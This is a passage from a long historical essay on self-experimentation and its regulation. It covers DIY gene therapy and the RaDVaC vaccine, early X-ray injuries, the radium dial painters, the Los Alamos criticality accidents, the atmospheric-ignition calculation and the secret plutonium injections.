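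Both companies told MIT Technology Review they would carry on (*Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy*, 2017). The Odin was selling copies of the myostatin DNA for $20, with a warning that it was not for injection. Zayner argued that a seller does not control what buyers do, and that a buyer would still have to multiply the DNA, purify it and find a way to get it into the body. Aaron Traywick, who ran Ascendance, said the Roberts experiment was legal because the company had not charged for the therapy.

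Traywick's defence was probably wrong. Zettler explains that most of the relevant prohibitions apply to anyone who sends an unapproved drug, or one of its components, across a state border, whether or not they charge for it. A federal appeals court once ruled that a man who gave his friends a home-made drug had not held it for sale. But that case concerned a narrower provision, which she doubted the FDA would need against a company.

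In February 2018 Traywick injected himself with an untested herpes treatment on stage at a biohacking conference in Texas. In March he invited the public to join waiting lists for his company's compounds, with places for the first 100 people, according to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Dead at Age 28, Ascendance Biomedical CEO Remembered for Pushing Boundaries*. He died in April. MEAWW's *'Citizen Bio'* reports that he accidentally drowned in a flotation tank with ketamine in his system, so his death is not evidence that the injection was dangerous.

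Watching Traywick's performance made Zayner regret having publicly injected CRISPR. In Zhang's interview *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR* (2018), Zayner predicted that one of these stunts would eventually injure someone. People had contacted The Odin solely to buy something to inject, and the company had tried to dissuade them, but it kept selling the DNA. Zayner reasoned that people would make these things anyway, and that selling the DNA openly at least let beginners ask questions.

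California responded with *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019), which requires anyone who sells a gene therapy kit in the state to say on the website and the package that it is "not for self-administration". The law does not forbid buyers to use the kits on themselves. Mill likewise accepted that sellers of poisons could be required to label them as dangerous.

The law may have had nothing to regulate. SP Foundation's *New Law Requires "Not for Humans" Label Added to DIY CRISPR Kits* (2019) objected that nobody sold a kit for editing human DNA. When reporters asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Ling Ling Chang, for an example, she pointed to a kit from The Odin that edits bacteria. The law may not cover even that kit, because it applies only to kits meant to facilitate gene therapy experiments.

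State officials also investigated Zayner in 2019 for practising medicine without a licence, then dropped the case. In *Finding a Regulatory Balance for Genetic Biohacking*, Guerrini, Sherkow and Zettler think that experimenting only on oneself is unlikely to count as practising medicine.

### The RaDVaC vaccine

From March 2020, while companies were still developing COVID-19 vaccines, the genome scientist Preston Estep and a group of colleagues made and took their own. They called themselves the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, or RaDVaC. The vaccine was a nasal spray containing synthetic fragments of the virus, which might provoke an immune response but could not cause an infection. George Church, the Harvard geneticist who had joined Hanley in defending self-experimentation, took it too. The group asked neither the FDA nor an ethics board for approval, according to Live Science's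 *Dozens of scientists and others took a DIY COVID-19 vaccine*.

In July RaDVaC posted its vaccine recipe for anyone to copy. The document named four authors and gave only the initials of about a dozen other participants, some of them foreigners on US visas (Boing Boing, 2020). Estep told Times Higher Education that people with limited laboratory experience could make hundreds of doses with about $1,500 of equipment and materials (*US scientists taking home-made Covid vaccines*). He had taken nine versions himself and knew of about 100 other users.

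In *Transparency is key to ethical vaccine research* (2020), Estep and Church answered critics who said the project would damage trust in vaccines. They argued that restricting vaccines to a privileged few would damage trust more. They also said that ordinary trials are unlikely to detect vaccine-enhanced disease, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse, and that they had designed their vaccine to reduce this risk. Their point about trials is fair, but a hundred users without a control group could not show that the design worked. In reply, the ethicists Caplan and Bateman-House listed what the project lacked, including animal trials, dosage studies, independent review, systematic follow-up and any plan to compensate people it harmed.

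The vaccine could also endanger people who never took it. In Scientific American's *Do-It-Yourself Vaccines for COVID-19*, Seema Shah and Euzebiusz Jamrozik noted that friends, staff and relatives were taking it on the scientists' recommendation. If they wrongly believed they were protected, they might take more risks and infect others. Without any action by a regulator, Estep took leave from a Harvard-affiliated genome project, partly because of the outrage over the vaccine, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Fringes of the Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020).

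Publishing the recipe was probably the part of the project least subject to the law. The FDA does not generally regulate medical information on the internet, Sherkow explained in University of Illinois News Bureau's *Do-it-yourself COVID-19 vaccines fraught with public health problems*, but it can intervene when someone ships the materials across state lines. Live Science described ingredients arriving by mail.

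### Using and supplying

Guerrini and colleagues explain that under US law, the FDA can classify a substance as a drug if its supplier intends it to treat disease or affect the body. The agency can infer that intention from a website, private remarks or the product's design, so a label saying "not for injection" may not protect a seller who promotes the product in other ways. It has no power over a kit meant only for altering bacteria, or over instructions from someone who does not supply the materials, such as one group's guide to building an adrenaline injector at home.

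The law is least certain about people who make a gene therapy and inject it into themselves. Zettler doubted that the FDA could do much about them if they had not bought a product marketed for human use. By July 2019 the agency had taken no public enforcement action against any biohacker for genome editing. Zettler and colleagues attributed this partly to limited resources and partly to the difficulty of finding people who work in private.

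Regulators also have principled reasons for restraint. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Genetic Self-Experimentation as Biomedical Research* (2019) mentions respect for people's control over their own bodies and the fact that self-experimenters cannot coerce themselves. A company that recruits patients, as Ascendance did, cannot use either argument. Zettler and colleagues note that even without a company, a group's coordination of its members' self-experiments can start to look like a clinical trial.

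This line between using and supplying is stricter than Mill's principle in one respect, because Mill would have let a buyer who understood what was in the vial accept the risk. The best argument for controlling sales is that buyers of an untested gene therapy usually cannot understand the risk, because nobody has measured it. Guerrini and colleagues compare unregulated sellers to the makers of nineteenth-century patent medicines, who had much more reason to advertise their products than to test them. If suppliers must produce evidence before they sell, buyers will eventually be able to learn the risks before consenting to them.

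Biohackers complained to Guerrini's interviewers that they could not understand the rules without a lawyer. Some also described desperate requests from people with genetic diseases, whom they had to turn away. Some European countries forbid genome editing outside licensed laboratories, but Zettler and colleagues think outright bans go too far. They want the FDA to explain its rules in plain language and talk to biohackers, as the FBI had already done with community laboratories. They also favour private controls, but admit that people can evade them. For instance, some DNA suppliers refuse to deliver to home addresses, and some biohackers have registered businesses to get around this restriction.

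An employer can sometimes restrict self-experiments more than the FDA can. In a more recent case, the scientist Chris Buck asked an ethics committee to let him take a laboratory yeast home and brew beer with it. The yeast was engineered to work as a vaccine against a common urinary tract virus. The committee refused. Buck then recreated the yeast at home with his own money, drank the beer and tested his own blood. He writes that the committee now regards this as unauthorised research on a human subject, for which he could lose his job.

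Buck argues, plausibly, that the federal research rules assume the investigator and the subject are two people. His other argument, that his experiment was personal healthcare, is harder to accept because he expected that the results might be publishable. It is odd that a committee is claiming authority over what Buck drank in the kitchen where he worked, when an ethics board said that Halassy, who grew her viruses in her professional laboratory, needed no review.

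Public law has changed little in the meantime. The FDA still had its 2017 statement on its website in September 2026, and *California Business and Professions Code § 22949.50* (2019) showed no amendments.

### Infection and inheritance

A rule about supply works best when a product stays in the body of the person who takes it, and a live virus may spread to others. According to Ascendance, Traywick injected a live herpes virus that lacked a protein it needs to enter new cells. If that was right, he could not have infected anybody. The company promised to publish tests for shedding, the release of virus from the body, but at the time of the injection the audience could rely only on the company's claim.

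Halassy's viruses were also live. Pugh and colleagues accept that such viruses can infect people nearby, but think that she chose ones with a good safety record and that careful handling can keep the risk low. Those precautions depended on her competence as a virologist.

The FDA has power over a treatment like Traywick's because someone supplies an unapproved drug, whether or not the drug is contagious. Someone who made a contagious virus alone and gave it to nobody could therefore be harder for the agency to regulate than a company that mails out harmless DNA. Guerrini and colleagues mention environmental laws and conditions on federal research money, which might also apply, though the funding conditions would not bind a self-funded amateur. In their reply to RaDVaC, Guerrini, Sherkow, Meyer and Zettler wrote that risks to bystanders generally call for independent ethics review. Mill's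 principle supports that view, but there may be no committee with the authority to require a home experimenter to undergo review.

A genetic change that passes to children also affects someone who has not consented. A clause in US federal spending law effectively prohibits research in which scientists create or modify human embryos to carry heritable changes, even if nothing is sold. Congress had adopted the clause before November 2018, when He Jiankui, a Chinese academic scientist rather than a biohacker, announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited.

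The clause concerns embryos, so it does not seem to cover an adult whose self-injection accidentally altered their sperm or eggs and who later conceived a child naturally. The danger is remote for now. Experts told MIT Technology Review that amateur gene therapies would probably be too weak to have much effect. If these therapies became stronger, controls on sellers would still not cover a parent who had made the treatment at home.

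## X-rays and radium: from injured pioneers to limits for workers

An X-ray burn cannot spread to other people as an infection can. After the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in November 1895, many experimenters burned themselves, carried on working and became heroes to their colleagues. Their professional societies gave advice that nobody had to follow. Meanwhile an American company exposed hundreds of young women to radium, a radioactive metal, and told them it was safe.

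### Experimenters who burned themselves

Within three months of the discovery of X-rays, one experimenter had produced a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head, as Doll recounts in *Hazards of ionising radiation* (1995). Another man, whose work exposed his abdomen for two hours a day, developed pain and diarrhoea. His symptoms cleared up during a fortnight in the country, came back when he resumed work, and disappeared after he shielded himself with lead, which made his case a better experiment than Pettenkofer's, though an unplanned one.

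The American physicist Elihu Thomson deliberately injured the little finger of his left hand by holding it in the direct beam of an X-ray tube over several days. The damage was severe, and in 1896 he warned others to avoid overexposure, or "there may be cause for regret when too late". Lambert, in *Radiation*, calls this one of the more absurd episodes of the period. That seems harsh, since Thomson risked only one of his own fingers and published a warning that other people needed.

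Many experimenters blamed the burns on electrical discharges from the equipment. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, insisted in an 1898 letter, *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, that the rays themselves could not burn. He wrote that anyone who burned a patient was "guilty of malpractice and should be sued". Experiments on rats in 1900 implicated the rays, and Rollins confirmed the result. Between 1900 and 1904 he published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use as little exposure as possible.

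Clarence Dally, a glass-blower, made X-ray tubes for the inventor Thomas Edison in New Jersey and tested each one by holding his hand between it and a fluorescent screen. When his left hand became swollen and painful, he switched to his right. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Clarence Dally*, surgeons removed his left arm, then four fingers of his right hand, and finally his right arm. He died of cancer in 1904, aged 39.

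Edison said he had warned Dally after the rays damaged one of his own eyes, but that Dally kept using the most powerful tube he could find. Dally depended on Edison for money when Edison gave this account. One of Dally's doctors told the reporter that Dally would have to live on Edison's bounty "or starve" (New York World's *Edison Fears Hidden Perils of the X-Rays*, 1903). Dally also had a wife and two sons to support. Edison kept him on the payroll and, with no regulator involved, abandoned the fluorescent lamp they had been developing because he thought it "would kill everybody who would use it continuously".

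### Memorials and professional advice

The same doctor called Dally "a martyr to science". *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910), an obituary of a Philadelphia radiologist, called his death from X-ray burns "a sacrifice on the altar of science". In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument to 169 people who had died from their work with radiation, and by 1959 the list had grown to 360. Doll thinks "victims" would have been a better word than "martyrs", because the dead had not known beforehand what might happen to them. This is true of the first experimenters, but less true of people who started after newspapers reported Dally's injuries.

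X-ray work became much safer without legislation. In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) compared early membership lists with a memorial book of victims and used the overlap to estimate how many people had worked with X-rays. They estimated the risk of eventually dying from radiation at 13% for Germans and 24% for Americans who started in 1896, though they call these two figures somewhat speculative. The risk was about 2% for Americans who started between 1900 and 1903, and close to zero by 1935. They attribute the fall to better equipment and more careful behaviour.

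This is good evidence for self-governance where the people at risk control the equipment. Operators could see the burns on their own hands and had a strong reason to buy a lead screen. It is not evidence about patients, and it is weaker evidence about slow diseases. In a 1944 study, March found that leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of deaths among American radiologists, against 0.44% among other doctors.

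Several things probably kept legislators from acting. Most of the known victims were doctors, who had chosen the work. Some operators also experimented on patients, and *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim* describes an early X-ray pioneer who did so. But injured patients could already go to court. *The great Galway x rays case 1904* describes Ireland's first negligence trial over medical X-rays. There was also no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, so a law could hardly have set an exposure limit.

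Some doctors thought the public was already too frightened. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* (1898), Stover complained that fear of burns was seriously hampering surgeons in Denver, and blamed a lurid newspaper story about a young woman who had lost the hair on one side of her head. The following year John Dennis, a New York journalist, proposed that states license X-ray operators and treat injuring a patient as a crime. Lambert notes that no one acted on this for many decades.

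The German Radiological Society published the first protection rules in 1913. Britain's Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915, but few people seem to have paid attention to it. In *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, Eller (1920) told fellow dentists that he had asked about protection when he bought his machine and was repeatedly assured that he did not need a separate lead screen. A year later his fingers broke out in a rash.

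American radiologists set up a protection committee in 1920, and a group of British scientists formed another in 1921. That March, the British radiologist Ironside Bruce had died of what colleagues believed was radiation-induced disease, and newspapers had questioned whether X-ray tubes were adequately shielded. The Röntgen Society responded by mocking the newspapers' scientific competence.

### The women who painted watch dials

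In 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor in New York, made a luminous paint by mixing a little radium with zinc sulphide, which glows when radiation strikes it. The company he co-founded, later called the United States Radium Corporation, hired women, some only 15, to paint watch dials in Orange, New Jersey. *The New Jersey Radium Dial Workers* (DeVille and Steiner, 1997) reports that more than 800 women worked there between 1917 and 1923.

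The women pointed their brushes with their lips so they could paint fine figures. The statistician Frederick Hoffman calculated that a woman who painted 250 dials a day and licked her brush fourteen times for each would swallow 1.75 grams of paint a day. Over a week, that paint would contain 15 to 125 micrograms of radioactive material, according to Sharpe's *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*. Supervisors told the women that the paint was safe and might even make them more beautiful, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013). Some of the women painted their hair, nails and teeth with it for fun.

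Specialists already knew that radium could injure people from outside the body. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had worked at the US Bureau of Standards and then for the company, later testified that bureau staff learned of the danger from a standard textbook. They handled radium with forceps and worked behind shields, as Coursey recounts in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (2022).

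The danger of swallowing radium was much less well understood. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body deposits it in bone, where it keeps irradiating the surrounding tissue. Yet the American Medical Association approved radium products for internal use from 1914 to 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the company, swallowed some to see how quickly it would clear from his urine. Von Sochocky and the company's chemist Edwin Leman both died of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow that radium can cause. The managers' early reassurances may therefore have been sincere.

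In October 1922, a local doctor reported a former dial painter whose jawbone was dying. He suspected phosphorus poisoning, for which employers had to pay compensation, so state officials inspected the plant. They found no phosphorus and concluded that nobody had broken the law. In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist at the state health department, wrote that he believed radium had damaged the jaw, which was correct, though he had no proof. Seven dial painters died between 1922 and 1924. Their death certificates listed syphilis among the causes, and no official investigated the deaths.

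### Martland's findings and the company's denials

Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, supplied much of the proof in 1925. He examined Leman's body that June and found 14 micrograms of radioactive material in it. With von Sochocky's help, he worked out two ways to test living people. They held an electroscope, which loses its charge faster near radioactive material, about 46 centimetres above the patient's chest. They also tested the patient's breath for radon, the radioactive gas that radium gives off as it decays. Von Sochocky found that his own breath was more radioactive than the workers'.

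In October Martland described radium poisoning as a new occupational disease, based on two autopsies and five living workers. By 1931 he had counted 18 deaths, five of them from bone cancer, among about 800 painters.

Martland helped the painters, but he was not always open with them. According to their lawyer's papers, which Coursey quotes, he took blood and breath samples from Grace Fryer, a former painter, and told her only that they were for "experimental purposes". In July 1925 he told her that radioactive substances in her body had caused her illnesses.

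The company had meanwhile asked Cecil Drinker, an expert on industrial health at Harvard, to investigate. He and two colleagues visited the plant in April 1924, found radioactive dust everywhere, and recommended precautions. The company's president, Arthur Roeder, blamed an infection from outside and threatened to sue if they published. The New Jersey labour department received an altered version of the report, which described every girl as "in perfect condition". When Drinker and his colleagues learned of this, they published the original in August 1925. The state's labour commissioner ordered the company to adopt all their recommendations, and the factory closed.

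Roeder also told the press in June 1925 that about fifty other factories did similar work and had never had such a problem. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, a consultant to the company, wrote in December 1926 that painting luminous dials was not an industrial hazard. He later accepted Martland's conclusion and said so in print in 1928.

### The 1928 settlement

New Jersey's compensation law covered only a fixed list of diseases, which included anthrax and lead poisoning but not radium poisoning. The painters therefore had to sue, and they had to do it within two years of the injury. Most had left the company long before anyone could tell them what was wrong. Three early suits ended in 1926 with payments of $9,000, $3,000 and $1,000.

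In May 1927 a young lawyer, Raymond Berry, sued on behalf of Fryer and four other women. That October, doctors exhumed the body of Amelia Maggia, who had died in 1922 and was a sister of two of the women. They found 48.4 micrograms of radium in her body, nearly 500 times the limit that a federal committee later set for workers.

The two sides disagreed even about whether the living women were radioactive. Flinn, Schlundt and the company's vice-president tested them in April 1928 and reported finding no radioactivity. Hughes, now working for Berry, had each woman breathe onto a zinc sulphide screen under a microscope. Radon in the breath of all five gave off particles that made the screen flash. In November, after the settlement, an independent physicist working with the company's own scientists measured the women and confirmed Hughes's result.

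The court adjourned the case until September because company witnesses would be abroad for the summer. Newspapers protested that the women might not live that long. In June the company agreed to pay each woman $10,000 at once and $600 a year for life, plus medical and legal costs, according to the University of Michigan's *Radium Girls*. The company did not admit liability. The federal judge who mediated the settlement had a financial interest in the company.

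The settlement did little for other painters. DeVille and Steiner count fewer than a dozen New Jersey workers who ever received compensation. Berry settled one more case, in 1930, and had to agree not to take any others against the company. In 1935 a federal court held that the two-year limit barred claims over employment that had ended long before.

The dial painters worked in a factory, and nobody had designed an experiment on them. Their case still resembles research, because the company was using a recently discovered substance whose effects inside the body were poorly understood, and its employees were among the first to experience them. By Edison's account, Dally ignored a warning, but the painters' employer had reassured them, so their wages could not count as payment for a risk they had knowingly accepted. Their consent did not meet Mill's requirement that it be "undeceived", even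 if the supervisors believed what they said. After the Drinker report, the company could no longer claim that it had no reason for concern.

### Eben Byers's tonic

Customers also swallowed radium. The makers of Radithor, a radium tonic, sold about 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930 as a cure for ailments from stomach ulcers to impotence. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist and well-known golfer, drank about 1,000 bottles and died in 1932 of disease caused by radiation.

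The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, had ordered the manufacturer in December 1931 to stop making false claims for the tonic. The order came before Byers died, but Lambert thinks his death did quite a lot to encourage tighter restrictions on radium. The American Medical Association withdrew its approval of internal radium the year he died. Until Congress changed the law in 1938, no federal agency could require sellers to show that a new medicine was safe before marketing it.

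### The first numerical limits

In the early 1900s, Rollins had suggested that an X-ray tube was shielded well enough if a photographic plate outside it did not fog within seven minutes. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a monthly limit for workers of one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. Lambert puts this limit at very roughly 700 millisievert a year. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of biological effect.

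Mutscheller's figure was an early tolerance dose, an amount of radiation that a worker could supposedly receive without ever being injured. *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes* explains that the concept assumed a safe threshold. Mutscheller and others were trying to prevent immediate injuries and did not account for cancers that appear decades later.

In 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm created the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee and adopted the British committee's recommendations with small changes. The roentgen, a unit based on the electric charge that X-rays produce in air, came into use the same year. In 1934 the committee recommended a tolerance dose of 0.2 roentgen a day for workers. Over 250 working days that is 50 roentgens a year, or very roughly 500 millisieverts, about ten times the present US limit for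 workers. By 1936 the American committee had adopted half the international figure, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*.

Both committees were voluntary and could only advise. They recommended nothing for the general public, who had no international limit until 1954. In the 1940s and 1950s, shoe shops used X-ray machines to show how children's shoes fitted. Some gave about 1 roentgen a minute, so a child could receive a radiation worker's daily limit in 12 seconds.

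There was already reason to doubt that a safe threshold existed, since Martland had suggested in 1931 that minute amounts of radioactive material might cause some cancers. The committees' limits were still a large improvement on having none. Radiologists had pressed for them, largely out of concern for their own safety. The dial painters had much more influence on the rules for radium.

In December 1928 the US Public Health Service held a conference on radium, under pressure from the public and from Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease. The Service then surveyed hundreds of dial painters and other radium workers. Factories had largely stopped painters from licking their brushes by the end of 1926, but the survey found up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in people who had started work since then. Among those who had started earlier, the highest figure was 11.3 micrograms.

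In May 1941 a federal advisory committee proposed a limit of 0.1 microgram of radium in a worker's body. Its members included Martland, Flinn and representatives of the radium industry. They relied on measurements by the physicist Robley Evans, and chose a limit they would be comfortable with if the workers were their own wives and daughters. They left this reasoning out of the published guidance. Their test resembles the rule that doctors should not ask patients to take a risk they would refuse themselves, except that the committee members imagined the risk to their relatives, not to themselves.

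| Harm recognised | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray burns, 1896 | First published protection rules, Germany, 1913 | 17 years |
| X-ray burns, 1896 | International protection committee, 1928 | 32 years |
| X-ray burns, 1896 | International daily limit for workers, 1934 | 38 years |
| X-ray burns, 1896 | Britain's first specific radiation regulations, 1961 | 65 years |
| State chemist blames radium, 1923 | Settlement with five painters, 1928 | 5 years |
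| Martland defines radium poisoning, 1925 | Limit on radium in a worker's body, 1941 | 16 years |

Part of the delay was technical. The international committee set its daily limit just six years after scientists agreed on a unit. The radium limit needed better instruments, because the federal survey's main method had a probable error of 0.3 microgram, three times the amount the limit would later allow. Evans's breath tests in the 1930s could detect much smaller amounts. But factories could have told women to stop licking their brushes without a unit or better instruments, and the practice did not largely end until almost four years after Szamatolski first blamed radium.

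## Los Alamos, weapons fallout and limits for the public

In 1943, two years after the federal limit on radium was set, the US Army opened a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design an atomic bomb. The staff made their own safety rules, and early accidents mostly hurt the staff themselves. Tests of the finished weapons then dropped radioactive dust on people in other countries, and limits on public exposure became a political question.

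### Daghlian and Slotin

Plutonium gives off neutrons, and a neutron can split another plutonium atom and release more. In a small lump, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reaction dies out. Surrounding the lump with enough material that reflects neutrons back into it lets the reaction sustain itself. Physicists call this the critical point, and a little beyond it the reaction can multiply in a fraction of a second. The bomb designers placed reflecting material around a core by hand to find out how much would bring it to that point.

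On 21 August 1945, a few days after Japan surrendered, 24-year-old physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram core. A guard, Private Robert Hemmerly, sat at a desk three or four metres away. Daghlian dropped a brick onto the core and set off a runaway chain reaction. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), he stopped it by taking the pile apart with his hands, and died within 25 days.

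The laboratory already knew how to keep people away from such work. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, describes experiments in which staff stood behind concrete blocks and pulled a cord to drop a cylinder of enriched uranium through a ring of uranium hydride. Two of the bursts were far larger than planned, but nobody received a dangerous dose. After Daghlian's death, managers banned anyone from doing hazardous experiments alone, but the ban did nothing to keep bystanders out of the room.

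Nine months later, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was about to leave Los Alamos. Alvin Graves, who planned to do experiments in his absence, asked to see how to bring a core close to the critical point. Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, who was checking other equipment about 15 feet away, joked that if Slotin was going to be that quick he would leave. Slotin lowered a hollow beryllium shell over the core that had killed Daghlian, and the gap between the upper and lower shells closed. Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the upper shell off in well under a second, but the radiation killed him nine days later.

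Witnesses disagreed about what had kept the shells apart. Schreiber said in a report a week later, which Malenfant reprints, that Slotin had put in wedges for safety and that they failed. According to *The Slotin Accident*, the guard, Patrick Cleary, recalled that Slotin was using a screwdriver to remove the spacers when it slipped. In the best-known version, Slotin used no spacers and held the gap open with the screwdriver blade. The difference matters because Schreiber argued that Slotin had nominally followed the rules.

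Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz followed up the men in 1979 in *What Has Happened to the Survivors*. The doses below are in grays, a unit of absorbed radiation energy. A few grays to the whole body at once can kill.

| Person | Neutron dose | Gamma-ray dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Daghlian, physicist (1945) | 2.0 | 1.1 | Died after 25 days |
| Robert Hemmerly, guard (1945) | 0.08 | 0.001 | Died of leukaemia in 1978 |
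| Louis Slotin, physicist (1946) | 10.0 | 1.14 | Died after 9 days |
| Alvin Graves, physicist | 1.66 | 0.26 | Severe radiation sickness; died of a heart attack in 1965 |
| Dwight Young, photographer | 0.51 | 0.11 | Died in 1975, aged 83, of aplastic anaemia and a heart infection |
| Patrick Cleary, guard | 0.33 | 0.09 | Killed in the Korean War in 1950 |
| Marion Cieslicki, physicist | 0.12 | 0.04 | Died of leukaemia in 1965 |
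| Raemer Schreiber, physicist | 0.09 | 0.03 | Died in 1998, aged 88 |
| Theodore Perlman, engineer | 0.07 | 0.02 | In good health in 1978 |
| Samuel Kline, physics student | Not given | Not given | Refused to take part in the studies; died in 2001 |

Two of the eight survivors died of acute leukaemia. That is a lot for so few men, but nobody can tell whether radiation caused either case.

Schreiber thought everyone in the room shared the responsibility except Perlman and Cleary, because the others knew enough to object and kept quiet. By that reasoning, the others' silence amounted to consent, but Cleary, who was there to guard the plutonium, could not have meaningfully consented. His recorded dose was larger than those of Cieslicki, Schreiber and Perlman, who were there as scientists and engineers.

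Schreiber doubted that new rules would prevent accidents. He wanted several people to read the plan for each new assembly, each with the power to veto it, and an observer at the bench to stop anything unsafe. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. He favoured remote control but warned that it needed a very fast way to halt the reaction. He thought the burst might have become a real explosion if Slotin's hand had not been on the shell.

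The deputy director suspended hand assembly until the laboratory could build a remote-control site. Schreiber designed machines and television links that let the staff work from a quarter of a mile away. No regulator ordered any of this, and the public heard little about it. Five days after the accident, the Army said the four men still in hospital were in satisfactory "immediate condition", but Slotin died four days later.

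Malenfant blamed management for ignoring the lessons of the earlier accidents, but still thought the operators had final responsibility for safety. He would have kept overseers out of the room unless they had as much experience as the people doing the work. This is a reasonable case for self-governance when the hazard is confined to the laboratory, as it mostly has been in criticality accidents. By 2000, plants that processed nuclear material had reported 22 such accidents, none of which caused significant radiation exposure beyond the site.

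### Igniting the atmosphere

Before Los Alamos existed, its future staff had considered a risk to everybody on Earth. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the question to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of that part of the project. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it could not happen.

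Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can form magnesium and helium and release about 17 million electronvolts of energy. For the burning to spread, hot air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The X-rays then escape from the heated region. The physicists compared the two rates in a safety factor:

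*safety factor = energy lost by radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion*

If the safety factor stays above 1, the fire goes out. Both processes depend on particles meeting in pairs, so their rates are proportional to the square of the air's density. The density therefore cancels out, and the safety factor depends on temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed a rate that they called extravagant. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, which it reached at about 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb far larger than any they were considering could have produced that temperature over a large enough volume. At that size, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would widen the margin. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still recommended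 more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The safety factor of 1.6 comes from a deliberately pessimistic assumption and is not a probability of disaster. The remaining danger was that the physicists had made a mistake. The report was also written after the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, so the project relied on earlier calculations when it went ahead.

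The "three in a million" figure comes from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck, published in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculations gave a slightly lower number. Compton gave no such threshold in his 1956 memoir, where he wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Bethe rejected the figure in 1976 and said that ignition was impossible rather than improbable. He was probably right about the figure, since the surviving calculation compares rates of energy and does not produce a probability.

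If Compton did apply such a threshold, it allowed a large risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting everyone who would never have been born.

Everyone who answered the question worked for the project or ran it. Wartime secrecy explains why they did not consult the public, but scientists with clearance could still have carried out an independent review. The Army did not warn families downwind of Trinity about the fallout, and it told the press that an ammunition store had blown up. Some researchers now want AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build more powerful systems.

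### The plutonium injections

Meanwhile, chemists at Los Alamos were handling growing amounts of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover it, warned early in 1944 that it might settle in bone as radium did, and the project's doctors wanted to avoid another disaster like the dial painters'. That August a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a chemist, and he swallowed some of the contents. The federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) cites a letter on plutonium hazards that the laboratory's chief doctor, Louis Hempelmann, sent to Oppenheimer on 16 August 1944.

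The doctors could base a safety limit for plutonium on the one for radium, but they also needed a way to tell how much plutonium a living worker had absorbed. Plutonium's radiation hardly leaves the body, so they planned to test urine. To interpret the tests, they had to know what fraction of the plutonium in the body a person excretes each day, and animal tests gave inconsistent results.

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients in Tennessee, New York, Illinois and California. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker who had broken bones in a car crash. One was a four-year-old boy, Simeon Shaw. Wright Langham of Los Alamos used the measurements to derive a formula for the share of the plutonium that appears in a day's urine, *t* days after it enters the blood:

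*share excreted per day = 0.2 × t^−0.74 per cent*

After 100 days, a day's urine contains about 0.007 per cent of the original plutonium dose, so a laboratory would multiply the amount it measured by about 15,000 to estimate that dose. The formula behind this estimate helped protect plutonium workers for decades.

The plutonium injections did not help the patients, and ACHRE later concluded that nobody had expected them to. It also concluded that, with one possible exception, the patients did not know what they had been injected with. Even the word "plutonium" was secret at the time. The doctors mostly chose people they thought had only a few years to live, so that slow cancers would not have time to develop, but they sometimes misjudged how long a patient would live. Albert Stevens, a house painter in California, was thought to have stomach cancer but had an ulcer. He lived for more than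 20 years after his injection and died of heart disease. By then he had received about 64 sieverts (64,000 millisieverts), the highest known dose in any human being. His average of about 3 sieverts a year was 60 times the present US limit for workers.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bomb project in January 1947. That year its general manager wrote that doctors must tell patients about such experiments, get their consent and have some reason to expect a benefit. The commission also kept the injections secret. An April 1947 memorandum told staff to hold back papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The last injection took place in July, a month before the judges at Nuremberg published their code. Most Americans learned who the patients were in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome wrote about them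 in the Albuquerque Tribune. President Clinton set up ACHRE the following year.

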